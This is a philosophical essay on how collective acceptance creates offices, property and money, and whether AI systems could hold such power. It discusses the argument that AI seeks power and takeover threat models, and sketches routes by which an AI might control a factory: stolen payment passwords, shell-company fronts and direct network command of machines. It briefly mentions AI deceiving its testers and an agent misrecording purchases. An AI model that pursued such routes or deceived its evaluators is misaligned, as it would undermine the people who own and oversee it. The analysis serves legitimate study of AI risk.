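# Institutional power from collective acceptance, and whether AI systems can hold it

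## Institutional power, physical control and the question about AI

Institutional power is the ability to get things done by using rights, duties, permissions and offices that other people accept. A judge can send a stranger to prison, and a company treasurer can move millions between accounts. Neither needs strength or a weapon, because other people recognize their offices and carry out their decisions. Physical control, by contrast, is command of machines, energy, computers or weapons that works whether or not anyone accepts a right to it. For example, a thief who hot-wires a car can drive it away without owning it.

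Most writing on institutional power is about human beings, alone or in groups. But some AI systems now run shops, spend money and choose whom to hire, and some researchers fear that later ones will try to take power from people entirely. Much of that power consists of money, property and official positions, which depend on what people accept. Could an AI system hold these things itself, or would it have to get its way by other means?

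### Brute facts and institutional facts

An institutional fact holds only because people accept it, while a brute fact holds whether or not anyone does. *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange between the philosophers Barry Smith and John Searle, gives the existence of the planet Earth as an example of a brute fact and the existence of Utah as an example of an institutional one. If everyone forgot about Utah, the deserts and the salt lake would still be there, but the state would no longer exist.

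The same line runs through ordinary objects. Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, compares a pocket knife with a twenty-euro note. The knife does its job because of its physical structure. Nothing in the structure of the note makes it buy lunch, and it does so only because people collectively accept it as money. (Searle builds a general theory of institutions on this contrast, and holds that institutional facts exist to create power.)

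Collective acceptance is a group's shared readiness to treat something as having a status, and it need not involve approval. A tenant who thinks private landlords should not exist but pays the rent every month accepts the landlord's status in this sense. One person also cannot abolish an institutional fact by refusing to go along with it. A bank can still take the house of a borrower who has stopped believing in its claim.

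### Power-to and power-over

*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) distinguishes two common meanings of "power" in discussing AI. Power-to is the ability to bring things about, such as swimming across a river. Power-over is a relation between two parties. Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. She might do this by making his life better or worse, changing his options, or influencing his beliefs and desires. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of a basketball coach, who decides how the players train and which positions they fill. The players consent and benefit, so power-over need not be bad for the people under it.

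This distinction is independent of the one between brute and institutional facts, though the two are easy to confuse. The swimmer's power-to is physical. A passenger with a train ticket can also reach the far bank, but only as long as the railway honours tickets. Power-over can also be physical or institutional. A mugger has power over a victim by holding a knife, and the coach has power over the players because they treat the coach as the coach.

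It can also be unclear who holds the power when a computer makes a decision. Under Lazar's rough test, a system very likely has power over a person if it can affect that person substantially, can act otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. He does not require the system to be conscious or morally responsible. A payroll program that docks wages by a fixed rule fails the test because the power belongs to the employer who wrote the rule. Lazar thinks that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude pretty clearly exercise power over their users. The test is useful, but this conclusion seems generous, since the companies behind the chatbots can retrain or withdraw them.

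### Power in the argument about AI risk

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a careful version of the main argument that AI systems will seek power. If a system makes plans toward an objective and understands the world well enough to see how money, computers or influence would help, it has a reason to gather and keep power, even if nobody intended that. This is because having more options makes it more likely that the system can reach an outcome it prefers, whatever its objective. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence, because many different final goals lead to the same intermediate goals.

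Carlsmith uses the example of an AI system running an electrical grid to distinguish power-seeking from ordinary malfunction. If the system sends electricity to only one of two towns in certain storms, it may do serious but limited harm. If it also hacks into other computers to improve its calculations, or resists when people try to take it off the grid, it is seeking power. In 2021 he estimated about a 5% chance that power-seeking AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. A year later he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

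Carlsmith defines power, roughly, as whatever is useful "in a given environment" to many agents with many different objectives. Bales adopts this definition and gives money as his first example, followed by technologies for computing and generating energy. Carlsmith's list of useful resources includes money, material goods, computing power, infrastructure, energy, skilled labour and social influence. His examples of power-seeking include taking control of factories.

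Electricity turns a motor regardless of who has paid for it, but a thousand euros gives its holder options only because many sellers are willing to accept it. Most money exists only as a record. Searle points out that a bank records how much each customer has and changes the amount by changing the record, so there is no cash for anyone to carry off.

This is consistent with the definition, which applies only "in a given environment". Money helps an agent where people accept it. But people can stop honouring money, and they might honour it for some holders and not others, so an agent that has it still depends on them. The same is true of a job title or a deed to land, but not of a working generator.

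The difference between physical control and institutional power is easy to miss in an experiment that Carlsmith cites. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world of movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of view and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams nevertheless learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. Carlsmith fairly reads this as a rudimentary case of AI systems "discovering" that resources are useful. But the locks worked regardless of who anyone thought owned the ramps, and the players needed no property rights, wages or banks. The result is therefore evidence about physical control and tells us little about institutional power.

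Some philosophers doubt that AI systems will seek power on a dangerous scale. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will therefore pursue it. Defenders of the power-seeking argument often treat the two as one claim. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument also requires that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that its leading versions do not establish this.

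Part of his case is that language models understand moral limits. He asked GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. He then asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research, and it answered that it would not. This is weak evidence, because an answer to a hypothetical question need not match what a system does when it acts. Carlsmith had already pointed out that a capable system with bad objectives would have reason to show its testers the behaviour they were looking for. Thorstad's separation of the two claims holds up better, but it doesn't address whether an AI system that did pursue money or office could come to hold either. That question doesn't depend on hostile AI, since people already hand money and staff to AI systems that are doing roughly what they were built for.

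### AI agents in December 2026

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions toward a goal without step-by-step human direction. Agents can now operate a computer much as an office worker does. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model can fill out online forms, update customer records and install software, and reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Agents are strongest on work whose results a program can check. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on such tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities that bear on AI research are also getting harder to measure. They are weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design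 new evaluations, its staff considered none of the resulting designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. Agents also run small businesses, with mixed results. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes an agent of the startup Andon Labs that advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers. Another of the startup's agents, facing dozens of simultaneous requests, recorded purchases it had never made.

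### The factory

Andon Labs also has a shop in San Francisco, described in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). The startup signed a three-year lease and put an agent called Luna in charge of opening the shop and running it at a profit, with $100,000 to spend, a company card and internet access. Luna picked the stock, set the prices and hours, and hired the staff. The shop has made sales but no profit. In August 2026 Andon Labs reported that Luna had recommended parting ways with a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna did so only after people at the startup told it to look up an attendance policy that it had written months earlier and then lost track of. They reviewed the recommendation and carried it out themselves. Luna's choices shape nearly everything a customer sees in the shop, but Andon Labs signed the lease and formally employs the workers.

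In a larger, imaginary case, an AI system tries to direct a factory with 100 staff, a bank account, a land title, an electricity contract and machines that take commands over a network. Directing the factory means deciding what it makes, who works when and what it buys, and getting those decisions to take effect. The system also passes Lazar's test, so it is not simply carrying out someone else's plan. A title here means the recognised right to an asset or an office, as distinct from actual control of it. Every part of the factory has a physical side and an institutional side, but the proportions differ greatly from part to part.

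| Part of the factory | Physical side | Institutional side |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 people who know how to run the plant | Employment contracts and a manager's authority to give instructions |
| Bank account | Entries on the bank's computers | The account holder's claim on the bank and right to order payments |
| Land | Ground, walls and a gate | Ownership, as the land register records it |
| Electricity | Current in a cable | The supplier's duty to deliver and the customer's duty to pay |
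| Machines | Motors and controllers that respond to commands | Ownership of the machines and permission to run them |

The AI system might go about directing the factory in any of these ways:

- People could recognise the AI system itself as the owner or the manager. The land register would carry its name, or the staff would follow its instructions because it held the manager's post.
- It could control assets without having title to them. With the password to the bank account, for instance, it could send payment orders that the bank takes to come from the account holder.
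- It could act through a front, meaning a person or company that holds a title while the AI system directs how it is used. A shell company might own the land, and a hired director might sign whatever the system drafts.
- A human owner could defer to it. She bought the factory for her own purposes and can overrule the system on any day she likes, but in practice she approves what it proposes. She has formal authority, the recognised right to decide, while the system has real authority, because it actually makes the decisions.
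- It could control the machines directly over the network, without regard to what the owner, the bank or a court thought of its right to do so.

A password moves money only because the bank treats the order as the account holder's and whoever receives the money treats it as money. Commanding a machine can involve the same kind of typing, but a lathe that gets a valid command turns regardless of how anyone treats the command.

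One route can also lead to another over time. An AI system might start as the owner's trusted adviser, get the payment passwords because asking her to approve each invoice is a nuisance, and later have a company set up to hold the land. At each stage, different people have to accept different things. For the system to own the land in its own name, the registrar and the courts would have to treat it as something that can own land. If a shell company owns the land, they need only accept the company, and they may never learn that an AI system is involved. If the owner keeps the land and defers to the system, the registrar and the bank don't have to accept anything new, because every document still carries her name.

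## How collective acceptance creates offices, property and money

When a registrar records a company as the owner of a factory site, the company can now sell the site, borrow against it and call the police about a trespasser, although the site itself hasn't physically changed. Searle's theory of how people create such powers simply by accepting them is the usual starting point, even for philosophers who think it is wrong.

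### From a wall to a line of stones

Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, imagines a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. At first, the wall physically keeps people out. Over time it decays to a line of stones that anyone could step over, but the line still keeps people out because they treat it as a boundary they must not cross.

Searle starts from collective intentionality, his term for the attitudes and actions that people and some animals share. A violinist plays her notes as part of an orchestra's performance of a symphony, and wolves hunt as a pack. Groups can also give things functions, so a log becomes a bench once people regularly sit on it. The log's shape makes it a good bench, but the stones have no shape that could stop anyone. They have what Searle calls a status function, which a person or thing can perform only because people accept that it has a certain status.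 As far as he can tell, other animals have nothing like this.

When people assign a status regularly, they follow a rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C". X is whatever meets certain conditions, Y is the status, and C is the setting where the rule applies. In chess, a certain position counts as checkmate. Searle calls such rules constitutive because the things they govern, such as checkmate, could not exist without them. Regulative rules govern things that people could do anyway. Hindriks, in *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology*, repeats Searle's example of the etiquette rule that diners should hold the knife in the right hand. People would still cut up their food without this rule.

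One status can also be the X for another. In the factory's electricity contract, some ink marks count as a director's signature, the signature counts as the company's agreement, and the agreement of both sides counts as a contract. The supplier then has a duty to deliver power, even before any work on the cable begins. Each step also relies on other institutions. There must be a company for someone to be its director, and the price in the contract makes sense only where there is money.

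### What a banknote lets its holder do

According to Searle, people give things a status to create deontic powers, which are the rights, duties, permissions and authority that come with that status. Landowners have authority over their land and a duty to pay tax on it. A driver with a parking ticket has only a duty, which Searle calls a negative power. All of these powers give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they feel like doing. Someone who has promised to give a lecture has a reason to turn up even if she would rather go to a museum.

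Searle writes the basic structure of institutional power as "We accept (S has power (S does A))", where S is whoever holds the power and A is an action. The power is inside the outer brackets because it depends on acceptance. A general can lift his own arm whatever anyone thinks, but he can order an army forward only while people accept his authority to do so.

The two formulas fit together in the case of a dollar bill:

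1. People in the United States accept a rule that paper from a certain official source counts as money.
2. This piece of paper came from that source, so it is money.
3. People also accept that money gives its holder the power to buy things and pay debts.
4. Whoever holds this bill therefore has that power.

"X counts as Y in C" covers the first two steps, and the power formula covers the other two. Hindriks, in *The Social Ontology of Money*, calls these two parts the base rule and the status rule. A base rule specifies what qualifies for a status in a particular place, such as which paper is money in the United States. A status rule specifies what the status allows or requires, wherever it occurs. (Hindriks also corrects Searle, who names the Bureau of Engraving and Printing as the source of the bills. The Bureau prints them, but the Federal Reserve issues them.) The distinction is useful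 because people can change one rule without changing the other. For example, a country could let a new kind of holder own land without changing what owners are allowed to do.

A banknote also confers a narrower power than it seems to. A shopkeeper has no duty to sell, so having twenty dollars doesn't give anyone a right to buy lunch. Hindriks describes money more exactly as a power to change who owns what, if the other party agrees.

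### Creating a fact by declaring it

Searle later made the stronger claim that people create every institutional fact by a kind of declaration. A statement such as "the cat is on the mat" is true if it matches the world. An order succeeds if someone changes the world to match it. A declaration does both, by making something true through describing it as true. For example, the chair of a meeting ends it by saying that it is adjourned. Searle thinks the officials who put the sentence about legal tender on American banknotes likewise made the notes legal tender by describing them that way.

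He extends this to cases in which nobody declares anything aloud. If a group of friends keeps putting off decisions until Sally arrives, they have made her the boss, without a ceremony or an earlier rule about who counts as one. Searle says that treating her this way represents her as the boss, and that this representation has the same logical form as a declaration. He thinks representations also help maintain statuses. An announcer who introduces the president as "the president" reinforces the office a little, and revolutionaries in Russia wanted everyone to say "comrade" because the old forms of address marked the old ranks.

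The claim looks overstretched when applied to Sally. If waiting for someone counts as a declaration, "people declare it" means little more than "people treat it that way". Hindriks (2013) similarly argues in *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* that Searle overestimates the role of language in institutions and that the notion of a status-creating declaration "confuses more than it enlightens".

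This criticism does not rule out a weaker claim, that people who confer a status must at least be able to represent a thing or event as more than its physical features, whether or not they put anything into words. Searle gives the example of a dog that can watch a man carry a ball over a line but cannot see him score a touchdown. Better eyesight would not help, because the dog would need some way of representing the event as more than a man crossing a line.

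### Founding the company

Suppose that three investors found a company to own the factory. They file forms, a registrar approves them, and the company exists. If "X counts as Y" applies to everything institutional, there should be some X that now counts as the company. But the certificate, the investors and the factory can't be that X, because the company would still exist if the certificate burned, the investors all sold their shares, or the company sold the factory.

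Barry Smith calls such things free-standing Y terms, because they have a status but no underlying physical object. In *The Construction of Social Reality* he uses money in the bank to argue against Searle, who had written that money always needs some physical form, even if only a blip on a computer disk. Smith replies that the blip is a record of the money, since nobody can buy anything with the blip itself. Debts raise the same problem. A debt can exist without an IOU to record it, and it would still exist if everyone who knew about it forgot it.

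Searle conceded that computer traces only represent money, but he did not think this damaged his theory. He said the formula "X counts as Y" was a useful reminder that statuses depend on people's attitudes, but that he could state the whole theory without it. He also argued that a status can outlast whatever created it. The obligation created by a promise, for example, continues after the person has stopped speaking.

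His fuller answer, in *Social Ontology*, is that in these cases the powers go directly to people. Two players can play chess blindfold, without a board or pieces. Having a queen then just means having certain powers to move within the game. Similarly, having a thousand dollars in the bank means having the power to buy things, and no object needs to carry that power. In a company, certain people count as the president and the shareholders and have powers and duties as a result, but nothing has to count as the company itself.

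For money, this answer is mostly convincing. Hindriks thinks electronic money is best understood as a property of the person who has it, but he doubts that all money is like this. If someone renounces her savings and throws the banknotes into the air, they remain money before anyone catches them, although for a moment they give power to nobody in particular. Epstein (2013), in *Social Objects Without Intentions*, worries that a theory that goes directly to people's powers leaves out the record that surely has to exist to make a bank account hold one sum and not another. Both points call for additions to Searle's theory, but neither is a reason to give it up.

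The answer works less well for the company. None of the three investors can sell the factory site as her own, because it belongs to the company. If the company fails, its creditors cannot collect from the investors' personal savings. Searle himself praises this arrangement, in which the company makes contracts and owes debts while its shareholders and officers are not personally liable. But then some of the powers and duties belong to the company, not to people. When the company sells land, the S in "S has power (S does A)" has to be the company, which has no body and can sign only because certain people's signatures count as its own.

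So Smith's objection limits "X counts as Y" but not the power formula. It also means that the bearer of a status, the person or thing that holds the status and its powers, need not be a physical object, and an AI system would not be the first owner without a body.

### Accepting a rule and accepting a holder

Most people who accept banknotes have no opinion about any particular note. They accept a general rule that notes issued by the central bank are money, and a note can satisfy that rule without anyone thinking about it. If the central bank issues a sealed bundle, the note in the middle is money even if nobody has ever looked at it.

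Epstein distinguishes between anchors and grounds. A rule's anchors are the facts that put it in place, such as people's acceptance of it. The grounds of an institutional fact are whatever makes a particular thing satisfy the rule. Some societies used cowrie shells as money without stamping or processing them, so the only condition for being money was being the shell of a certain snail. A nineteenth-century West African treasure hunter could have correctly mapped deposits of money at the bottom of the sea, even though nobody had accepted those shells one by one and nobody had seen most of them.

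The reverse can happen too. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Smith imagines a forger who floods Albania with fake dollars. Everyone there trusts them, but an American bank would turn them away. Smith objects to Searle that these notes count as dollars in Albania but are not dollars. Searle replies that what makes a dollar real still involves acceptance, because people accept certain "preferred criteria" for what counts as a dollar, and the forged notes fail them however many shopkeepers take them. This seems right, but it requires "counts as" to mean "meets the criteria that people accept", when most readers would take it to mean "is treated as".

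Rule-level acceptance is acceptance of the general conditions for having a status, while holder-level acceptance is treating a particular person or thing as having it. Smith gives another example in which the two conflict. A man murders the owner of a house, buries her under concrete in the cellar and alters the property records. Everybody now believes that he owns the house, but he doesn't. If the accepted rules of inheritance pass it to a niece abroad, she owns it even though she has never heard of it.

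The murderer still benefits from the house. He can live in it, let rooms, and perhaps sell it to someone who suspects nothing. Forged dollars likewise buy lunch in Albania as well as real ones do. Holders' everyday power depends largely on holder-level acceptance, because tenants and shopkeepers rarely check. But this power lasts only until someone does. If the police dig up the cellar, people can take the house away from him by applying the rule they accepted all along, without repealing a law or changing a custom.

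Informal authority doesn't depend on a rule about who holds it. Sally's friends never had a rule for who counts as the boss, so she has no conditions to meet and is the boss if they treat her as the boss. Much of the authority in an ordinary workplace is like this, such as the authority of an experienced machinist whom everyone consults before touching the old press.

The same reasoning applies to owners that the people who made a rule did not expect, such as an AI system listed in the land register as the owner of the factory. If the accepted rule lets only certain kinds of owner hold land and the system is not one of them, then, like the murderer, it is not the owner, even if the bank and all 100 staff sincerely treat it as one. If the rule's conditions do cover the system, although nobody had such a case in mind, then, like the niece, it is the owner, even if everyone finds the idea absurd.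 People could also change the rule. The staff could also start following the system's instructions, as Sally's friends follow hers, without anyone checking a register.

People sometimes disagree about the rule. *The Construction of Social Reality* describes cases from Germany after reunification. A single house might have three claimants: a Jewish family who had fled in the 1930s, a man who bought it from the Nazi government and later escaped to the West, and the person East Germany then sold it to. On the island of Rügen, the office that handled such disputes reported up to twelve claimants for a single property. Smith asks what could make one set of criteria override the others. If that also depends on what people accept, they can disagree about it too, and the same question arises again.

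Searle replies that he is describing what such disputes are about and has no formula for settling them. Judges and lawyers settle them, and in the end perhaps armies do. He also denies that there must be a fact, independent of human observers, about who owns a thing. It seems to follow that a disputed house may have no settled owner until some authority decides, and that the authority's power to decide depends on acceptance. The status of a new kind of claimant could easily be unsettled in the same way, with no clear rule for or against it.

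Neighbours and officials can also disagree about whether someone owns a property. Searle takes an example from the economist Hernando de Soto, who found that many people in poor countries have no deeds to homes that everyone around them recognises as theirs. On Searle's theory, their ownership is real but limited. A bank will not lend against a house without a deed, so the owners' deontic powers do not extend to dealings for which the wider society requires papers.

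### Accepting without approving

A tenant who objects to private landlords but pays the rent accepts the landlord's status without approving of it. According to Epstein, Searle changed his term from "acceptance" to "recognition" in 2010, which sounds less like approval.

Rights are useful because they bind people who would prefer to ignore them. If property rights bound only those who were glad that the owner owned the thing, they would give little protection against anyone who wanted it. This is why Searle puts so much weight on reasons that do not depend on desire. He adds that statuses tend to work best when people hardly notice them. In a stable country, people take courts and offices for granted. By contrast, dictators such as Hitler and Stalin worried constantly about subversion from inside, despite the enormous force at their disposal.

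Acceptance differs from giving in to a threat. Someone who hands her wallet to a mugger has not accepted that he has a right to it, and she would have no reason to hand it over if he dropped the knife. A tenant, by contrast, would still owe the rent even if nobody came to collect it. The two motives are often mixed, as when people pay their taxes partly because they owe them and partly because they fear the penalty.

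People don't need to understand what they accept, either. Epstein cites an argument by Petri Ylikoski and Pekka Mäkelä that a monetary system could survive even if everyone believed that the value of coins was a natural property of the metal. People could still buy bread with the coins while being wrong about what made them money. Likewise, the factory's suppliers could dislike the idea of an AI manager, or misunderstand how it came to be in charge, and still fill its orders.

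### Whose acceptance is needed

The "we" in "We accept (S has power (S does A))" is vague. It could mean everyone in a country, most people, or only the officials who keep the records. Searle's critics disagree about whom it includes, and some of them doubt that acceptance explains as much as he claims.

Margaret Gilbert, who has developed her view since *On Social Facts* (1989), begins with two people going for a walk together. If one walks ahead without a word, the other has standing to object, which they would not have if the two merely happened to be walking side by side. Gilbert argues that each has openly expressed a readiness to commit with the other, and that this creates a joint commitment neither can cancel alone. She explains a group's rules in the same way. The members jointly commit to accepting a rule as a body, and each then owes it to the others to comply.

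On this view, only the acceptance of the parties to the commitment counts. If all 100 workers had jointly committed to following a new manager, a worker who began ignoring her would wrong the other 99 as well as the manager. This account fits a partnership or a small workplace fairly well, but it is harder to see how everyone who uses the dollar, including tourists who have never met an American, could share a joint commitment. Gilbert argues that large populations can have joint commitments if their members express their readiness to commit openly enough. But the looser that standard becomes, the closer her account comes to Searle's view that people simply go along with the rule.

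Hindriks agrees with Gilbert that Searle needs some form of collective commitment to explain why institutions bind people. The argument has some force, because people might all happen to regard Sally as the boss while each expects to drop the idea whenever it becomes inconvenient, and it isn't obvious that any of them would then have a duty to obey her. Searle's formula includes Sally's power but doesn't explain how people's acceptance makes it binding.

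Raimo Tuomela also explains institutions by collective acceptance, but he allows a much smaller group to do the accepting. According to Epstein, Tuomela recognises that not all members of an institution understand its rules, so in groups with an internal structure he requires acceptance only from the "operative" members. For land, these would presumably include registrars and judges. On this account, an AI system would not need the public's acceptance to own the factory site, but it would need the acceptance of people whose job includes checking whether applicants qualify.

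Epstein thinks even this requirement is too strong. Economists and monetary officials disagree about what modern money is, so they can hardly all accept the same rule for it. He suggests that different kinds of fact can put a rule in place, including explicit agreement, the intentions of a few people whose practice spreads, or even regularities in what people do. His objection is strong for money, which banks create in many ways that few people could describe. It is weaker for land titles and company offices, because officials usually work from a written rule and refuse applicants who do not meet it.

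Miller (2005), in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, objects that some rights need nobody's acceptance. He argues that Aboriginal communities would not lose their moral rights over their ancient artefacts if Australian society refused to accept those rights. On Searle's theory, a society that never respected human rights would apparently not be violating any. Hindriks also objects that people have human rights even when nobody recognises them. Searle treats human rights as a status that people assign to human beings just for being human. He thinks they can justify this by appeal to human nature and what is valuable in it. That may explain why a society ought to recognise the right to free speech, but it does not explain how a prisoner could already have that right in a society that denies it.

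Miller and Hindriks seem to be right about moral rights, but this barely weakens Searle's account of institutional power, because Miller agrees that whether a community respects a right may depend on its attitudes. He calls this trivially true, but it is the important part for someone trying to use the right. A family may have an excellent moral claim to a house and still be unable to sell it because no registrar will record the sale.

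Miller also argues that a person or thing can have a status without being able to do what that status is for. He describes a fully accredited surgeon who has every right that goes with the job but cannot perform an operation, and always arranges for competent colleagues to do the work. Miller concludes that the man is not really a surgeon. Similarly, after an economic collapse, a government can insist that its currency is money when hardly anyone will trade goods for it. People who hold the currency keep their legal rights but cannot buy much with it, so official recognition does not guarantee institutional power.

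Miller suggests that people could use a rare kind of shell as money without anyone having rights or duties connected with it. Each person would take shells because she expected others to take them from her. Economists often explain institutions as patterns that people keep up because others do. Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, replies that one cannot even ask the right questions with such accounts. Miller's traders would have no official to complain to if someone refused their shells, and he grants that an official currency with enforceable rights would be much more stable.

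## What keeps acceptance in place

A baker who takes a twenty-euro note for bread is in much the same position as Miller's shell traders. If she expected her flour merchant to refuse the note next week, she would have good reason to refuse it today, even if it were still legal tender.

Searle's theory explains what people accept when they accept a banknote or a director, but it explains less well why they keep accepting it. Much of the work on that question uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

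### Conventions

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of convention in his book *Convention* (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates it with two people who want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's. They don't mind which, so each should go wherever the other is going. If both expect to meet at Luigi's, neither can do better by going to Fabio's alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by being the only one to change course.

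For Lewis, a regular way of behaving in some recurring situation is a convention if:

- everyone follows it and expects everyone else to follow it;
- people have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that everyone follow it, provided that all but one already do;
- there is some incompatible alternative that everyone would prefer to follow on the same terms.

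All of this must also be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right meets these conditions, with driving on the left as the alternative. A convention can arise without a meeting or an authority, as when prisoners of war settled on cigarettes as their currency.

Gilbert objects that some conventions survive although few people follow them, such as sending a thank-you note after a dinner party. She also thinks Lewis's definition leaves out the idea that people ought to follow a convention. Lewis anticipated this second objection, and answered that people who break a convention usually frustrate others who were relying on them, so the others reproach or distrust them, and the convention tends to become a norm. Gilbert replies that a tendency is not enough, because a group could follow a convention in Lewis's sense without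 ever thinking that anyone ought to. She seems right about the definition, but Lewis's point helps explain why conventions last, since anyone who thinks of breaking one can expect trouble from other people.

Property fits Lewis's definition badly. The economist Robert Sugden points out that someone holding on to a field wants others to back off, not to do the same.

### Rules in equilibrium

*Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) gives an account that also covers property. Suppose two people want to use the same piece of land. If both use it, they fight and get 0 each. If only one uses it, the user gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both stay away, they get 1 each and the land is wasted. Each should therefore use the land if the other will stay away, and stay away if the other will use it. There are two stable outcomes, one with each person as the sole user, and the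 payoffs don't favour either person.

They can solve the problem with a signal both can see, as drivers do with a traffic light. One such signal is who arrived first. If both follow the rule "use the land if you were first, otherwise stay away", they never fight, and neither gains by breaking the rule while the other keeps it. If each arrives first half the time, each gets 1.5 on average. An entry in a land register could serve as the signal instead, and would leave less room for argument about who arrived when.

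Some animals do something similar. Male butterflies of one woodland species fight briefly over patches of sunlight, and the one already there nearly always wins. Hindriks and Guala don't count this as an institution because butterflies, unlike people, can't represent the rule or swap it for another. On their account, an institution is a rule that people can put into words or symbols and that each has reason to follow as long as the others do.

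The second half of this definition distinguishes rules that are in effect from rules that exist only on paper. A French law of 1799 forbidding women to wear trousers was still on the books in 2010, long after people had forgotten it. On many American highways the official limit is 65 miles per hour, but the police rarely stop drivers who go slightly faster, and traffic moves at up to about 75. Drivers have a reason to stay below 75, and the police have a reason to leave them alone if they do, so 75 is the limit in practice.

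Searle replies that expectations of this kind can't produce a right. "Use the land if you were first" is an instruction, and no right to the land follows from it. When Hindriks and Guala sum up their rule, they write that the first occupier "has the right" to exclusive use, and Searle asks where the right came from. He also points out that his duty to keep a promise doesn't depend on whether other people keep theirs, and for all he knows, most people break most of their promises.

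Searle is right that the numbers in the land game don't contain a right. But he agrees with Kant that if everybody always broke their promises, the institution of promising would cease to exist. So the institution needs expectations to survive, even if a promise doesn't consist of them. Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, usefully distinguishes defining institutions from analysing them. Searle has the better account of what a right is, but Hindriks and Guala better explain why people keep respecting one.

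### Whether to obey a new director

Suppose that the factory gets a new director, and each of the 100 staff has to decide whether to obey her. Those who obey get 3 if she prevails, perhaps in the form of a secure job and a bonus. If she doesn't, they lose 2, because whoever replaces her will remember who took her side. Those who refuse get 0 either way. If p is the chance that the director prevails, a worker who obeys can expect:

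3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2

This is positive when p is above 0.4, so a worker who cares only about these payoffs will obey if she thinks the director has more than a 40% chance.

That chance depends on whether the staff themselves obey, since a director whom nobody obeys won't last long. The simplest assumption is that p equals the share of the staff who obey.

| Staff who obey | p | Expected payoff from obeying | Payoff from refusing |
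|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −1.95 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.20 | −1 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 3 | 0 |

General obedience is stable because each worker who expects the other 99 to obey gets 3 by obeying and nothing by refusing. General refusal is also stable, because anyone who obeyed alone could expect to lose 1.95. When exactly 40 obey, the staff are indifferent, but this balance is fragile because one more worker obeying or refusing gives all the others a reason to do the same.

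The staff can move from one stable state to the other without anyone changing her mind about the director. If everyone expects only 30 people to obey, obeying has an expected payoff of −0.5, so they all refuse. The owners then call a meeting and announce that the bank will release wages only on the director's signature. If each worker leaves the meeting expecting 60 people to obey, the expected payoff rises to 1. They all obey, and the next day it is 3. The public announcement helps because a worker who received a private letter might believe it and still doubt whether the others had received one.

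This arithmetic does not depend on who the director is. If the owners made an AI system the director, a worker who thought the idea ridiculous would still have reason to follow its instructions if she expected 60 of her colleagues to do so.

The director stays in charge only as long as the staff expect one another to obey, while the other stable state, in which they all refuse her, doesn't depend on such expectations. Hindriks and Guala discuss a similar game, the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. They count hunting stag together as an institution but not hunting hares, because a hare hunter can ignore what the other is doing. Refusing the director is like hunting hares, since its payoff is 0 whatever the others do.

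The game leaves out people who obey because they think they have a duty to. If 41 of the 100 staff would obey a properly appointed director whatever the others did, p could never fall below 0.41. General refusal would no longer be stable, and the other 59 would obey out of self-interest. This is one way to combine Searle's view with the game, since a sense of duty in less than half of a group can keep the rest obeying.

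### How obedience collapses

The game also treats all 100 staff as alike. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) drops this assumption to explain why revolutions surprise people. In his model, people gain by publicly siding with a party, and they gain more when it has more support. But they also lose something by hiding what they really think. Those who dislike the government most desert it first, and others wait until the opposition looks stronger. Until they desert, they all pretend to support the government, which Kuran calls preference falsification.

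The factory example shows how suddenly such pretence can end. Suppose many of the staff privately dislike the director and will obey only if the odds are better than 40%. The ten who dislike her most will refuse once fewer than 95 people obey, and the next ten once fewer than 92 do. Five more groups of ten will refuse when the number falls below 82, 72, 62, 52 and 42 respectively. The remaining 30 have no feelings about her and will refuse when it falls below 40.

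As long as all 100 obey, nobody has a reason to stop. If five of the ten most hostile refuse an order, 95 still obey and nobody else joins the refusal. If six refuse, only 94 are left, so the other four in their group refuse too. That leaves 90, which is too few for the second group. When they refuse, 80 are left, which is too few for the third, and so on until only the indifferent 30 remain and they give up too. The sixth refusal is enough to end the director's authority, although a count the day before would have found all 100 obeying in either case.

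Kuran's main example is the Iranian revolution. In September 1977 a CIA study found Iran to be an island of stability and the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, leading the opposition from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would put down the unrest. In December Khomeini's lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April. The Shah left Iran in January 1979.

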